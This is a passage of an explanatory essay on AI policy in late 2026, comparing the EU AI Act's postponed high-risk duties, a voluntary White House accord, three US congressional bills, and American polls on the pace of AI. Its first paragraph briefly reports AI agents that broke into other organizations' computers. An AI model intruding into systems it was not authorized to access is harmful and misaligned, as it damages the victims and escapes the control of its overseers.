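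Their argument applies better to AI's benefits than to some of its dangers. A new medicine has to go through trials, manufacturing and clinics before it helps anyone, but the agents that broke into other organizations' computers didn't need anyone to adopt them. Slow institutions can make such harms worse, as when Australian officials took days to act on OpenAI's email. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could automate its own research. In their first trials, experts clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, and the team plans to repeat the experiment as models improve.

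### Laws and bills at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which passed in 2024, places heavy duties on AI in "high-risk" uses. As passed, these uses included hiring, marking exams and many medical devices. Developers must manage risks, keep detailed records and allow for human oversight. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

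The United States has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline follows from the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

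*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress that go further, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Measure | Legal force | Main requirement | Can it limit how fast AI improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Law, but postponed | Checks and records for AI in sensitive uses | No |
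| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety teams and outside auditors | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before each release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testers inside companies, binding standards and liability for harm | Yes |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles the drug rules that accelerationists criticize, because a developer would have to wait for permission. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so it may change less than it seems to. Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

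The SAFE AI Act, the most far-reaching proposal, would let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. An accelerationist has good reason to call this heavy regulation, especially if officials could tighten the limit while a model was in development, as they tightened the rules for nuclear plants during construction. The liability rule fits accelerationist ideas better, because a company could release a model without proving it safe and would pay if the model harmed outsiders, although no company could pay for a catastrophe.

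The sponsors say the bill's emergency powers target models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Those powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps quadrupling every year, models will handle tasks eight times as long by then.

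The FRONTIER Act is much lighter. Its original version, from July, based duties on the developer's size and aimed for uniform national rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A draft from June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so companies could still face the conflicting rules that accelerationists dislike.

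None of these measures is a worldwide ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, but that in September senators expected neither the ban nor several milder bills to move forward. Companies that ask for regulation don't always support strict versions of it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated for being weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

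The EU's high-risk duties are the most likely of these measures to delay benefits that trials have already measured, because they can apply to medical AI, while the American bills concentrate on the most advanced general-purpose models. Someone who mainly wants better cancer screening has more reason to worry about the European law, even though safety advocates' fears about superintelligence are not its main motivation.

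### What polls say about consent

The best recent American poll comes from the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. It surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, using a panel chosen to represent the country. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

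Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans gave the first answer. The margin of error for Republicans alone is larger, so they may be about evenly divided. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation, so many people want both.

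*Trump and AI* (2026) reports a more lopsided result from a different question. In an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 76 percent chose safety and 12 percent chose innovation when asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" The margin of error was 4 points. The document doesn't name the pollster, and the question didn't mention any downside to prioritizing safety. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another poll, in which over half of American voters opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI.

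These results make it hard for accelerationists to claim that the public has agreed to the present pace, but they don't show public agreement to a pause either. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about losing a job and want retraining or stricter tests instead of a halt. The AP-NORC question also didn't ask people to give anything up. Häggström wants consent from well-informed voters and a solid majority of the world, but American adults are about 3 percent of the world's population.

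Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would accept new medical treatments arriving five years later if the delay lowered the risk of human extinction from 5 to 4 percent. They could then vary the delay and the risk. Asking in China, India and Nigeria as well as the United States would show whether people with less access to medicine choose differently.
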